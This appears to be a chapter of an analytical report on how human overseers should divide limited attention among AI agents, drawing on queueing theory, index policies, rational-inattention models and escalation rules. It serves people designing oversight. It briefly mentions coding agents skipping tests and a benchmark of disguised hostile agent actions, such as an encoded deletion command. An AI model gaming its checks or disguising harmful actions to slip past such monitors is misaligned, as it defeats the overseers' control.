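### Looking again after a good or bad reading

An overseer who only needs to know whether a process is within limits can let the last reading decide when to look next. Elkind worked out such a rule for the same report. Let ρ(τ) be the correlation between a reading now and the value after a time τ, let Y be the last reading (measured from the average), and let σ be the usual spread. As time passes, the best forecast drifts from Y back to the average, and the uncertainty grows towards σ. The overseer should look again when

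$$\rho(\tau)\,Y+n\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho(\tau)^2}=L^*$$

where L* is the limit and n sets the risk that she accepts (n = 2.33 for a 1% chance that the process is over the limit at that moment).

Suppose the limit is two standard deviations above the average and the correlation between readings decays exponentially, falling to 37% after an hour. After an average reading, the overseer can wait 40 minutes before looking again. If the reading is halfway to the limit, she should look again after 8 minutes, and if it is three-quarters of the way, in less than 2 minutes. If the limit were two and a half standard deviations above the average, she would never have to look again after an average reading, because the chance of being over the limit is below 1% even with no information. This corresponds to approving items unread when they fall below the attention threshold.

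Both rules assume that an unobserved process drifts gradually. The sampling theorem assumes a limit on how fast the process fluctuates, and Elkind's rule assumes that the overseer knows how long the last reading remains useful. An agent that can delete a customer database in one step has no such limit, and a reassuring reading from a minute earlier may be of little use.

Even when processes drift gradually, two can need attention at once, and one has to wait. Senders and colleagues therefore proposed treating attention as a queue, in which processes arrive when they are due for a look and the observer serves them one at a time. The model takes each process's drift as an input, expressed as a distribution of times between its demands for attention. Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969) returned to the subject in a simulation study, *Human Visual Sampling Processes*.

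Filling an overseer's hour is a bad idea because waits grow sharply as her spare time shrinks. In a standard queue, where demands arrive at random and the lengths of looks vary widely (exponentially, in the textbook case), the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a look, where u is the share of her time in use. With 18 agents that each need two looks an hour, averaging 50 seconds each, she is busy half the time and the average wait is 50 seconds. With 34 agents, she still has a little spare time on average, but the average wait is about 14 minutes.

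### When loss builds up between looks

None of these rules weighs the harm from looking late against the effort of looking. A simple calculation does. Suppose that an agent occasionally gets stuck and stays stuck until the overseer looks. As long as this is rare, the chance that it is stuck grows steadily with the time since her last look, and so does the expected loss per hour. Call the rate of growth g (how often it gets stuck per hour, times the cost of each hour stuck). If she looks every T hours and each look costs her F, her average loss per hour is

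$$\frac{gT}{2}+\frac{F}{T}\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2F}{g}}$$

An agent that gets stuck four times as often needs checking only twice as often. The same formula holds for a quantity that changes at random with no tendency to return to normal, if the loss is quadratic.

An overseer with a fixed number of looks should divide them in proportion to the square root of each agent's rate, g. If four agents have rates in the ratio 64 : 16 : 4 : 1 and she has 15 looks an hour, they get 8, 4, 2 and 1. Giving them equal numbers of looks would raise the total loss by about half. If the number of agents doubles and she still has 15 looks, each agent gets half as many, and the total loss is four times as large.

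Here she never abandons the least important agent, because its losses keep growing until a look is worthwhile. But if a process returns to normal by itself, her uncertainty about it stops growing and the value of each look fades. If the correlation decays exponentially with time constant α, and ignoring the process loses her w an hour, a look can save at most wα/2. When the attention a look uses is worth more than that, she does best never to look. A designer therefore needs to know whether an agent's errors correct themselves or remain until someone finds them.

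The formula for T also gives a way to choose which process to look at next. Rearranged, it implies that a look after t hours is worthwhile if the attention it uses is worth no more than gt²/2. The overseer can calculate gt²/2 for each agent and look at the agent with the highest value. In the example, this value reaches 1/2 after seven and a half minutes for the agent with g = 64 and after an hour for the agent with g = 1, which reproduces the 8 : 4 : 2 : 1 division.

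A rule of this kind is an index policy. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) develops one for operators who share a fleet of delivery robots. Each robot moves through a series of waypoints, and at each step it may advance, stay where it is or get stuck. An operator can take over a robot whether or not it is stuck. For each state, a robot's Whittle index is the hypothetical charge for an operator's help at which helping and not helping are equally good. This charge serves as the price of attention. Operators help the robots with the highest positive indices.

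The method requires indexability, which means that the set of states in which it is best to leave a robot alone only grows as the charge rises. Dahiya and colleagues prove that this always holds if the operator drives the robot to its next waypoint. If the operator can only reset the robot where it stands, the condition holds when resets succeed often enough, at least 14.6% of the time in one of their examples.

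In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the index policy did at most about 13% worse than the best possible policy, and the gap grew with the number of robots per operator. Computing the best policy was infeasible for larger fleets, but in tests with up to 25 robots the index policy beat the simpler rules it was compared with. Sending operators at random to robots that were already stuck did worst. Each robot's indices do not depend on the other robots, so adding a robot to the fleet does not change the existing indices.

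The model makes the strict assumption that an unattended robot gets stuck with known probabilities, independently of the others, and stays stuck until an operator helps. It also assumes that the software assigning operators sees the state of every robot at every moment. An overseer can use the policy to choose which robot to help once she knows which ones need it, so it suits an agent that stops and reports an error much better than one that carries on with a wrong answer. The policy also does not extend to every fleet. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking computed agent by agent is optimal when agents can look for missing information themselves as well as ask a shared person.

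### Where the allocation rule breaks down

The rule that equalises remaining losses assumes that agents' errors are unrelated. But agents that run on the same model or follow the same instructions often go wrong together, which can make the overseer's job easier. If the best numbers at the two warehouse sites always moved together, the overseer could learn both by reading about one site, and the total loss would be about 17 hours instead of 42. Partial correlation helps much less. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt point out that learning one quantity perfectly reduces the variance of another only by a fraction equal to the square of their correlation. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and even 0.9 leaves about a fifth.

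When errors are correlated, it is often better to study what the agents have in common. If two agents have a weight of 10 each and a correlation of 0.8, their uncertainty splits into a shared part with a weight of 18 and a difference between them with a weight of 2. The overseer should spend her first 1.6 bits entirely on the shared part. Sumner did much the same when he read the translation guide for the Bun rewrite himself. The overseer can do this only if her screen shows the shared part, for example in a summary of errors across all agents. Separate logs may not show it. Correlated errors also need attention at the same time, so the queue can be much longer than average on a bad day.

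The rule also assumes that switching between agents uses no capacity. Suppose that turning to an agent, finding her place and remembering what it was doing uses half a bit. With 4 bits and one site, she would then attend only to stock and prices, because the third of a bit that the rule gives to deliveries isn't worth the switch. Her loss would rise from 8.6 hours to 13. For instruments, Senders's constant C represents this overhead, which is mostly the time the eyes take to move and settle. The overhead is probably much larger for an overseer returning to a long coding task, which favours fewer, longer looks.

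Finally, the rule assumes that the overseer can learn a third of a bit. Some evidence is useless until she has read all of it. Whether a code change frees a piece of memory too early may depend on one line in each of two files, and reading only one of the files tells her nothing. If each warehouse agent's log took 3 bits to read and was useless until she finished it, an overseer with 4 bits could read only the one about stock. She would lose 22 hours a day and have one bit she could not use. Maćkowiak and colleagues contrast rational inattention with an older approach, called sticky information, in which people occasionally learn everything and learn nothing in between. An overseer who has to read whole files is closer to that model, and the square-root rule for how often to look will probably serve her better than dividing up bits.

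## Finding the rare, severe failures that go unexamined

Even an overseer who divides her attention as well as possible leaves some failures unexamined, and whoever designs her job needs to know which ones. The hardest to classify are failures that are both rare and severe, because their low probability makes them less worth examining while the harm they do makes them more so. Whether she should examine them depends partly on how one measures the effort it takes.

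### Preparing for normal times and for a rare event

The allocation rule in the warehouse example comes from Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model of planning. In the model, tomorrow will be either normal times or a rare event. Each person decides today what to do in each case and carries out the plan tomorrow, when it is too late to think. All the information they need is available today, but they can process only κ bits of it.

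An overseer is in this position when she writes instructions for emergencies. She might need one instruction for the common case of a purchasing agent that orders slightly too much, and another for one that an outsider has hijacked. In the model, each instruction is a number, such as how far to cut the agent's spending limit, and the loss grows with the square of the error in that number.

Write p for the probability of each case, δ for the cost of an error in it, and Ω for the variance that remains after she has prepared, with r for the rare event and n for normal times. As in the warehouse, the best division leaves the same probability-weighted loss in both cases, provided that both get some attention:

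$$p_r\,\delta_r\,\Omega_r=p_n\,\delta_n\,\Omega_n \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\delta_r\,\Omega_r}{\delta_n\,\Omega_n}=\frac{p_n}{p_r}$$

The ratio δ_rΩ_r/δ_nΩ_n is the loss she should expect when the rare event occurs, divided by the loss she should expect in normal times. If the rare event is a thousand times less likely than normal times, the ratio is a thousand. If errors in the rare event become more harmful, she prepares more until the ratio is a thousand again. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt conclude that good decisions in normal times are no reason to expect good decisions in a rare event.

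She may also do best not to prepare for the rare event at all. With w again for the weight of each case (probability times cost of error times prior variance), this happens when

$$w_r\le \frac{w_n}{4^{\kappa}}$$

In words, she could spend all her attention on normal times and still have at least as much to lose there as she loses by ignoring the rare event. Above that point, and until the rare event takes all her attention, it gets

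$$\kappa_r=\frac{\kappa}{2}+\frac14\log_2\frac{w_r}{w_n}$$

Suppose an overseer has 3 bits of attention, is equally unsure about the best action in both cases, and faces a rare event a thousand times less likely than normal times. If errors in the rare event are 10 times as severe, its weight is a hundredth of the weight of normal times. This is below the cutoff of 1/64, so she gives it no attention. If errors are 100 times as severe, its weight is a tenth, and she gives it about 0.67 bits. She starts preparing for the event once errors are about 16 times as severe. A fourth bit would lower that threshold to about 4 times.

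Suppose also that acting without preparation would lose her an average of one hour in normal times. When errors in the rare event lose her 100 times as much time, her preparation leaves an expected loss of about 0.04 hours in normal times and 40 hours in the rare event. When they lose her 10 times as much and she ignores the rare event, she loses about a minute in normal times and 10 hours in the rare event. Her loss in the rare event is then only about 640 times her normal loss, because she already gives the rare event no attention and can't give it less.

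Maćkowiak and Wiederholt allow for quick thinking on the day by letting people process a fixed amount of extra information once they know which case has occurred. This has the same effect as being less uncertain about both cases from the start. Losses fall in both cases, but the best division of preparation between them does not change.

### Limited liability and following others

People often bear only part of the harm they cause. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt model this as limited liability, a floor below which a person's payoff can't fall. An overseer has such a floor if the most she can lose is her job.

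The floor reduces preparation for the rare event even when it is equally generous in normal times. The overseer was already less prepared for the rare event, so she makes larger errors in it and more often reaches the floor, where a still larger error makes no difference to her. She therefore has less reason to prepare for the rare event and moves attention to normal times. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt prove this for the case where errors are equally harmful in both, provided the floor applies only to fairly large errors. The effect is stronger if the rare event is bad in itself, because she then starts closer to the floor.

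The model above fixes total capacity, so attention can only move from one case to the other. If capacity is not fixed and each additional unit of attention takes the same effort, total attention can also fall. *Information Processing and Limited Liability* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) shows that in this case a person with limited liability acquires less information overall, and that the reduction is largest for very bad and very unlikely events.

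In the approve-or-block model, capping the overseer's losses can sharply raise her attention threshold, the fault rate below which she approves every action without checking. Suppose a fault does 50 hours of damage but she never bears more than 10 of them. With c = 1 and λ = 5, the threshold rises from about one fault in 120,000 actions to about one in 36.

Preparation also suffers when people want to do what others do, which economists call strategic complementarity. For instance, if several overseers share a set of agents, an emergency shutdown may work only if every overseer orders it. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that such a motive makes an uneven division of attention more uneven. If an overseer's colleagues haven't thought about the rare event, their actions will hardly depend on its details, so those details matter less to her as well.

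Their formulas show how large this effect can be. In the 3-bit example, if each overseer's best action depends half on the situation and half on the average action of the others, a rare event in which errors are 100 times as harmful gets 0.34 bits of attention instead of 0.67. Errors would have to be about 61 times as harmful, instead of 16, before anyone prepared for the event. If the motive to match others is stronger still, a small change in the event's probability can cause a large shift in attention. When people gain by doing the opposite of what others do, attention becomes more even.

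### The empty page in the manual

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt apply the model to the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant. In their account, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling system, and pressure built up inside the reactor buildings. The staff decided to vent one of the reactors, but the emergency manual had no instructions for venting without electricity, so they spent the night working out how to do it. By the next afternoon the pressure was beginning to fall, but shortly afterwards a hydrogen explosion destroyed the building.

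They attribute the gap in the manual to the low probability of the event and the limited liability of officials at Tepco, the company that ran the plant. They add that knowing how to run a reactor on an ordinary day helps little when the cooling has failed.

People had thought of the danger beforehand. In June 2009, at a meeting on the plant's safety that several Tepco officials attended, someone pointed out that an earthquake in 869 had sent a tsunami more than two miles inland in the same region. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt make the same point about two financial crises. Prices of insurance against default implied that Lehman Brothers had about a 0.2% chance of defaulting before August 2007 and about a 3% chance in the year before it failed. The figures for the Greek government before and after Lehman's failure were almost the same as these two. In the published version of the paper, *Lack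 of preparation for rare events* (2018), they therefore describe people in such crises as "consciously unprepared".

The Fukushima case fits the model but isn't strong evidence for it. The model predicts that the manual would have no page on a total loss of power if its writers thought the probability was close enough to zero, but the page would also be missing if they had never considered the possibility. A warning at a meeting in 2009 doesn't show what they believed when they wrote the manual.

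### When more preparation would be better

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt also ask whether a planner who could redirect people's attention, but not add to it, would want them to prepare more for rare events. If people bear all their own losses and don't affect one another, the planner would change nothing. Neglecting the rare event is then the best use of limited attention, even if the losses are severe when it occurs. So if an overseer was unprepared for a disaster, that doesn't by itself prove she had divided her attention badly.

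Limited liability changes the answer. Society still bears the losses that the overseer escapes, so the planner wants more preparation for the rare event, under much the same conditions as before.

When people want to match one another, better preparation by one person makes the average action suit the situation better, which can directly benefit everyone. But it also makes the average action vary more with the situation, so others have more to keep track of. The planner wants more preparation for the rare event only if the benefit outweighs this extra burden.

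Their remedy for limited liability is to require a plan. A bank's owners can make its managers write one for a severe and unlikely crisis. Since the owners have limited liability too, regulators can require a "living will", a plan for winding the bank up in an orderly way, as the Dodd-Frank Act does in the United States. An employer could likewise require an overseer to write instructions for particular failures that she would otherwise leave out.

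All these results are about preparation, not monitoring. In the model, everyone sees at once that the rare event has occurred, but they may not know what to do. An overseer who reads agents' work usually knows what to do, such as blocking a fraudulent payment, but may not recognise the problem. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt also assume that nothing people do affects the probability of the event, whereas good monitoring stops some failures before they do harm. The model applies directly to emergency instructions, drills and plans for undoing an agent's work, but only by analogy to reading what the agent does.

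The effort also comes at a different time. An overseer has to write emergency instructions before knowing whether the emergency will happen, so its rarity reduces the expected benefit of the work but not the effort. In monitoring, rarity may reduce the effort as well, depending on how one measures attention.

### Two ways to price the same look

Suppose an overseer reviews the orders a purchasing agent places and the payments it makes. One order in 100 is a duplicate, which takes 10 hours to sort out. One payment in 10,000 goes to a fraudulent supplier, which does 50 hours of damage. Blocking a sound order or payment wastes an hour.

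If each nat of attention reduces her payoff by λ = 5, the approve-or-block model's test applies, and she should look if the average in that test is above 1.

Suppose instead that the overseer can learn about a case only by inspecting it completely, which takes three minutes (0.05 hours) and always gives the right answer. She would otherwise approve the case, so inspecting it saves her pL hours on average, and she should do it if pL is more than 0.05. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt mention models of this kind, by the economist Ricardo Reis, as an alternative to their own.

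| Failure | p | L | Mutual information: look if above 1 | Flat charge: look if above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate order | 1% | 10 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| Payment to a fraudulent supplier | 0.01% | 50 | 3.0 | 0.005 |

With mutual information she examines payments and approves orders unread. With the flat charge she does the opposite.

If attention is measured by mutual information, her best plan for 10,000 payments catches the one fraudulent payment about 92% of the time, wrongly blocks about four sound ones, and takes about 34 hours. About 33 of those hours go to the payment that is in fact fraudulent, and the 9,999 sound ones together take less than half an hour, or about a sixth of a second each. Inspecting all 10,000 at three minutes each would take 500 hours and save at most 50.

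Because mutual information is an average, the overseer spends effort on recognising a fraudulent payment mainly when there is one to recognise. Rarity therefore reduces both the expected effort and the expected benefit, so her choice depends on how severe the fault is relative to λ. This description is reasonable if bad payments stand out and she can dismiss the rest almost without looking, but not if she has to open each payment and compare it with an invoice.

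With mutual information, the attention threshold falls roughly exponentially as the loss L grows, while with the flat charge it equals the charge divided by L. In this example, the two thresholds cross at a loss of about 22 hours. The overseer leaves more unexamined with mutual information when the loss is smaller than that, and with the flat charge when it is larger.

### Other measures of effort

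Economists have proposed several replacements for mutual information, and only some of them make rare faults harder to find.

Woodford (2012), in *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, modifies Sims's theory. He assumes that people's perceptions are as accurate on average as a limit on processing capacity allows, given the environment they have adapted to. A channel's capacity, in Shannon's sense, is the most information it could carry across all possible mixes of inputs, rather than the amount it carries for the actual mix. The quick look that is right nine times in ten provides only 0.025 bits at a fault rate of 1%, but it requires a channel with a capacity of 0.53 bits, whatever the fault rate. For an overseer with this kind of limit, a quick look therefore takes up as much capacity when faults are rare as when they are common.

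In *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, Hébert and Woodford (2021) model information costs as depending on how alike two states look. They report that this predicts behaviour in perceptual experiments more accurately than mutual information does. In an earlier working paper, *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, they describe the idea as making it more costly to run experiments that give different results in similar states. For an overseer, this means that a fraudulent payment that closely imitates a real one takes more effort to detect than a crude one. But their family of costs generalises mutual information, so using it doesn't by itself remove the discount for rare faults.

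The proposal that removes it most clearly is by Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*. They distinguish the effort of processing information from the effort of producing it. Sims's theory is about the reader of a newspaper, and theirs is about the newspaper, which has to find things out. They assume that two independent pieces of evidence cost as much together as they do separately, and that a test which works half the time costs half as much as one that always works. With two further conditions, these assumptions determine the cost almost completely. For an action that is either a fault (F) or sound (S), it is

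$$\beta_{FS}\,D(F\,\|\,S)+\beta_{SF}\,D(S\,\|\,F)$$

Here D(F‖S) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly the evidence points towards a fault, on average, when there is one. D(S‖F) measures how strongly the evidence points towards the action being sound, on average, when it is. The coefficients β measure how hard it is to obtain each kind of evidence.

The fault rate doesn't appear in this formula, so the quick look that is right nine times in ten has a D of 1.76 nats in both directions whether faults are common or rare. If duplicate orders and fraudulent payments are equally hard to recognise, that look takes the same effort for both. It avoids more expected loss among the orders, where pL is 0.1, than among the payments, where pL is 0.005. So if a look at the payments is worth the effort, the same look at the orders is too, and she should never examine payments while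 approving orders unread. The same holds for any measure of effort that doesn't depend on the fault rate, including the flat charge.

Pomatto and colleagues also show that the mutual-information cost of certainty is low. Suppose a coin comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Watching one toss costs 0.19λ. Watching infinitely many, which reveals the coin's bias, costs 0.69λ, less than four times as much. Under their measure, a hundred tosses cost a hundred times as much as one.

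Their coefficients can also make it harder to show that something never happens than to show that it does. They use Karl Popper's example of swans. A glance at the sky might reveal a black swan and disprove the claim that all swans are white, but it is much less clear what single observation could prove it. If attention is measured by mutual information and both possibilities start out equally likely, a small chance of disproving the claim takes as much attention as an equal chance of proving it. Under their measure, proof can take more attention by any factor. For an overseer, certifying that an agent never pays fraudulent suppliers can therefore take more attention than finding a single bad payment.

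A designer can choose between these measures by looking at what the overseer does. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) suggests that the cost should not depend on a person's beliefs when it is a market price or a physical cost of producing information. This covers an outside reviewer's fee per case, an hour of machine time for running an agent's code, and probably reading a contract from beginning to end. Mutual information is more suitable for scanning a list in which most entries are obviously fine, and many jobs include both kinds of work.

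### Wrong beliefs that nobody corrects

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows how rare each failure is. If her estimate is wrong, whether she finds out depends on whether it is too high or too low.

In the approve-or-block example, the overseer examines an agent's work only if she believes its fault rate is between 2.8% and 20.4%. If the rate is 2% but she believes it is 5%, she examines the work, finds fewer faults than she expected, and can revise her belief. If the rate is 5% but she believes it is 2%, she approves everything unread and sees nothing that would correct her. If she believes it is 25%, she blocks everything unread and doesn't learn from looking either, but people whose sound work she has blocked will probably complain. The threshold formulas omit the benefit of learning about an agent's fault rate because they treat each action as if it were the last. An overseer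 who expects to supervise an agent for years should therefore examine some work even when the formulas imply approving it unread, for example through random audits.

Even people who see every occurrence of a rare event can come to underestimate its probability. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt give an example in which the true probability is 1% per period, and people start out believing that, about as firmly as if they had seen one event in a hundred periods. After a hundred periods without the event, their estimate falls to 0.5%. Their reasoning is sound, and a run that long without the event happens about 36% of the time. In the preparation model, each halving of the believed probability reduces the attention given to the rare event by a quarter of a bit. If the event then occurs, their estimate doubles to 1% and their attention to it rises again.

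An overseer who approves work unread may not notice a failure. Suppose she starts with the same belief, with an expected fault rate of 1%, then approves 1,000 actions unread and hears no complaints. If she counts every action as sound, her estimate falls to about 0.09%. But if only one in ten missed faults comes to light without inspection, the correct estimate is about 0.5%. If a missed fault loses 20 hours and an inspection takes a flat three minutes, she should inspect every action when the fault rate is above 0.25%, so relying on the lower estimate would lead her to skip inspections she should make. If missed faults never come to light, she learns nothing from the lack of complaints, and her estimate should stay at 1%.

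People may also prepare less for a disaster when they are unsure how likely it is. *Disasters with Unobservable Duration and Frequency* (Acharya, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) models an economy in which nobody knows how often disasters occur. This uncertainty leads people to think it more likely that the current state will in effect last forever, so they have less reason to prepare during a calm period. Similarly, an overseer may take a new agent's lack of recorded faults as a sign that it has none.

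The first failure may then leave her more confused. *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence* (Sundaresan, 2022) models people who prepare for possible events by collecting information about them, and who do best to ignore events that are sufficiently unlikely. When such an event occurs, their uncertainty rises because they know so little about it. This makes it harder to focus their later preparation, so the uncertainty persists. An overseer who has just seen an agent do something she had ruled out may likewise have many new things to worry about and no good way to rank them.

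A failure that nobody has imagined is a different problem, because the overseer assigns it no probability. In the formulas p is zero, so the product of p and the loss is zero however large the loss. Evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero, at least if she updates in the standard way. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model doesn't cover such cases, since they argue that the events they study were unlikely but not unthinkable.

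A designer can at least reserve some probability for failures that aren't on the list, using past incidents to make a crude estimate. If 3 of the last 20 incidents were of a kind that nobody had listed beforehand, then perhaps 15% of future incidents will be too. This estimate doesn't describe the failures, so the overseer can't look for them directly. It is mainly a reason to read some work without a particular fault in mind.

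### Listing what goes unexamined

With these pieces, a designer can draw up a list of failures that an overseer will probably leave unexamined:

1. List the failures that each process could produce, using its own incidents and near misses and those of similar processes elsewhere. Add a row for failures that aren't on the list.
2. For each failure, estimate its probability per action (p), the loss that the overseer herself would bear, and the loss to society, meaning everyone affected. Estimate also the cost of a false block (c), the price of attention (λ) and the time that a complete inspection takes.
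3. Using the overseer's own loss, work out whether she would look under mutual information and under a flat charge. If one inspection would reveal several failures, add up their values of pL before comparing the total with the flat charge.
4. Repeat with p ten times higher and ten times lower.
5. Repeat everything with society's loss in place of the overseer's own.

The table shows the result for four separate processes when c = 1, λ = 5 and a complete inspection takes 0.05 hours. "Depends" means the result changes within the tenfold range for p.

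| Failure | p | Her loss | Society's loss | Her loss, mutual information | Her loss, flat charge | Society's loss, mutual information | Society's loss, flat charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong packing label | 0.1% | 2 | 2 | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Duplicate order | 1% | 10 | 10 | depends | depends | depends | depends |
| Payment to a fraudulent supplier | 0.01% | 50 | 50 | examined | ignored | examined | ignored |
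| Leak of customer data | 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 | ignored | ignored | examined | depends |

The designer can leave wrong packing labels alone, since nobody gains from examining them at these prices. For duplicate orders, the most useful thing would be a better estimate of p. For fraudulent payments, p hardly matters within this range, and the designer needs to find out how the overseer reads payments. If she can tell at a glance that a payment is sound, she will probably catch most of the fraud, but if she has to open every invoice, she probably won't look. (With the flat charge, inspecting every payment only just breaks even if fraud is ten times as common as the designer thinks.)

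The data leak is the most worrying failure. The overseer ignores it under both the mutual-information and flat-charge models, even if it is ten times as likely as the designer believes, because she bears only a hundredth of the harm. With society's loss of 1,000 hours, the mutual-information model makes inspection worthwhile at practically any probability, so it doesn't help decide when to inspect. The flat-charge model gives a more usable threshold of one leak in 20,000 actions, above which inspection is worthwhile. The designer's estimate of one in 10,000 is above that threshold. Telling the overseer this estimate won't make her inspect, because at her own loss of 10 hours the threshold is one in 200.

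## Deciding which cases to escalate

An overseer of many agents usually relies on a program, or on the agents themselves, to decide which cases to escalate to her. Whoever sets the escalation rule therefore decides how she spends much of her attention.

### Management by exception

The engineer Frederick Taylor described a well-known rule for escalation, the exception principle, in *Shop Management* (1903). Under this rule, a manager receives only short summaries that compare results with past averages or with a standard. An assistant reads them first and points out the exceptions, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then see how things stand in a few minutes, which leaves him free for "broader lines of policy" and for judging the important people under him. Taylor contrasted this with a manager who lets a mass of detail cross his desk and puts his initials or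 stamp on it, feeling that he is "keeping in close touch with the entire business".

Taylor's attention to unusually good results is useful for overseeing agents too. If a coding agent suddenly finishes in half the usual time, it may have found a better method or skipped the tests.

Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000) turned a similar idea into an economic model. Workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the exceptional or harder ones. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to find out who can solve each problem, since otherwise each problem could go straight to the right person. Workers try first and pass up what they can't solve, which saves the specialists' time for problems that need them. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* surveys later work of this kind and reports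 that the first empirical studies had confirmed many of its main implications.

Both schemes assume that a subordinate can recognise an exception. Taylor's assistant has averages and standards to compare against, and Garicano's worker knows when a problem is beyond him. In *Change Identification*, Lewis (1976) complained that very little had been written on what an exception is, although managing by exception requires a definition. He defined it as a significant change with an identifiable cause. An agent that has applied the wrong tax rate since its first day would not count as an exception under this definition, because nothing has changed.

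An agent that is wrong without any sign of doubt won't escalate. If an agent escalates 60% of its faults and the overseer catches half of those, they stop 30% of all faults. A perfect overseer would raise this to 60%, but the other 40% would never reach her. Finding those requires checking work that the agent did not escalate, for instance by random sampling.

### Ranking cases by what a look would gain

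Even when a program can tell which cases are risky, sending the overseer the riskiest ones may waste her time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or uncertain. This is a reasonable first filter, but it doesn't account for whether the reviewer would recognise a fault.

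Suppose an overseer can review 50 cases a day, each taking the same time, and has at least 50 of each of two kinds to choose from. Payments to suppliers are seldom wrong, and she catches half of the wrong ones by comparing them with the invoice. Changes to some memory-handling code are often wrong, but she doesn't know the library involved and catches almost none of the faults. She never blocks a sound case.

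| | Payments | Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 2% | 30% |
| Loss from a missed fault | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Share of faults she catches | 50% | 2% |
| Expected loss per case if unread | 0.4 hours | 6 hours |
| Saved by one look | 0.2 hours | 0.12 hours |
| Saved by 50 looks | 10 hours | 6 hours |

If the overseer ranks cases by risk, she checks the code changes first, whether she measures risk by fault rate or expected loss, and saves 6 hours a day. She would save 10 hours a day by spending all her looks on payments.

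So a designer should rank cases by the expected gain from a look per unit of attention. If d is the share of faults that she catches, f the share of sound actions that she wrongly blocks, and t the time that a look takes, the gain for a case that would otherwise go ahead is

$$\frac{p\,d\,L-(1-p)\,f\,c}{t}$$

The time each check takes matters as much as the other factors. If a payment took twice as long to check as a code change, the overseer could check only 25 payments in the time she needs for 50 code changes. Checking the payments would save 5 hours and checking the code would save 6, so she should check the code first.

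The marginal value of her attention is the time saved by the last look that fits into her day. With plenty of payments, that is 0.2 hours per look. If only 30 payments arrived, she would spend the other 20 looks on code and save 8.4 hours in all, and one more look would be worth 0.12 hours. A new class of cases is worth escalating only if a look at one saves more than the marginal value.

In the approve-or-block model, she chose d and f by deciding how closely to study each case. Here they are fixed, which is more realistic when she lacks the skill to do better by trying harder. They must also be estimated from evidence about her, not from the agent's record. Among other measures, Reid and colleagues suggest tracking the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch, which gives an estimate of d. Even a rough estimate can be useful, since twenty known faults of each kind would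 nearly always distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 2%.

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, the study of guards that pause an agent's actions, proposes a similar rule for future work. The rule would escalate cases according to the expected benefit of a review, given how much of the reviewer's attention is left. The study's own guard uses a risk threshold.

### Blocking a class by default

In the example, approving 50 code changes unread would lose 300 hours, and looking at them all would save only 6. The overseer could instead block them all, which takes no attention. If a false block wastes one hour, blocking loses an average of 0.7 hours per change, compared with 6 for approving. Blocking all 50 would therefore lose 35 hours, 265 fewer than approving them. Approving unread is the better default only if a false block wastes more than about 8.6 hours.

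Payments, by contrast, should go ahead unless she finds something wrong, because at a fault rate of 2%, approving a payment unread loses 0.4 hours on average and blocking it loses 0.98.

When code changes are blocked by default, reviewing them helps only by releasing sound ones, and this overseer's review would do more harm than good. She would release nearly all the sound changes, gaining 0.7 hours per change, but also 98% of the faulty ones, losing about 5.9 hours per change. Her review would be better than blocking every change only if she caught more than 88% of the faults.

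It would be better to send the changes to someone who knows the library, as in Garicano's hierarchy, or to have the agent redo them in a form that automatic tests can check. A specialist is especially valuable if a false block wastes a lot of time. If it wastes 10 hours, approving is the better default, and a specialist who catches 60% of the faults saves 3.6 hours per look, 18 times as much as our overseer saves on a payment.

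*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) compares human review of suspicious bank account applications with rejecting them all. A program flagged the applications, and nine simulated fraud analysts and a classifier (a program that makes the decision itself) divided the work of deciding them. In the central scenario, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. For every hundred flagged applications, rejecting them all cost as much as 4.79 missed frauds, compared with about 4.0 for assigning them at random to the analysts and the classifier, and 3.4 for the paper's proposed method. When a missed fraud cost only 3.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer, rejecting every flagged application cost more than twice as much as the proposed method.

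However, part of the analysts' advantage was built into the simulation. Alves and colleagues generated only analysts whose decisions would cost less on average than rejecting everything, because anyone worse would harm the team. That requirement is sensible for a simulation, but a designer can't assume that a real overseer meets it. The overseer in our example falls far short of it for code changes.

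### When each look makes the next one worse

The ranking so far assumes that the gain from reviewing a case does not depend on how many cases the overseer has already reviewed. If reviewing tires her, each escalation also reduces what she gains from later ones.

Suppose each look lowers an overseer's chance of catching a faulty payment by one percentage point for the rest of the day, a loss of 0.004 hours for each payment still to come. Looking at a code change in the morning saves 0.12 hours, but if 40 payments follow, her reduced alertness loses 0.16 hours. The same look at the end of the day causes no such loss. An escalation rule for an overseer who tires should therefore subtract the loss on later cases from the value of each look. This loss is greatest early in a shift with valuable work ahead.

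In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan simulates this effect for a coding agent. He wrote 125 actions that such an agent might propose and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. He made the set hard on purpose by including 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguised or hostile ones, such as a file-deletion command encoded to hide its purpose. Automatic rules scored the clear cases for risk from 0 to 100, and a language model, Claude Haiku, scored the rest. A guard then escalates every action whose score reaches a chosen threshold and lets the others run.

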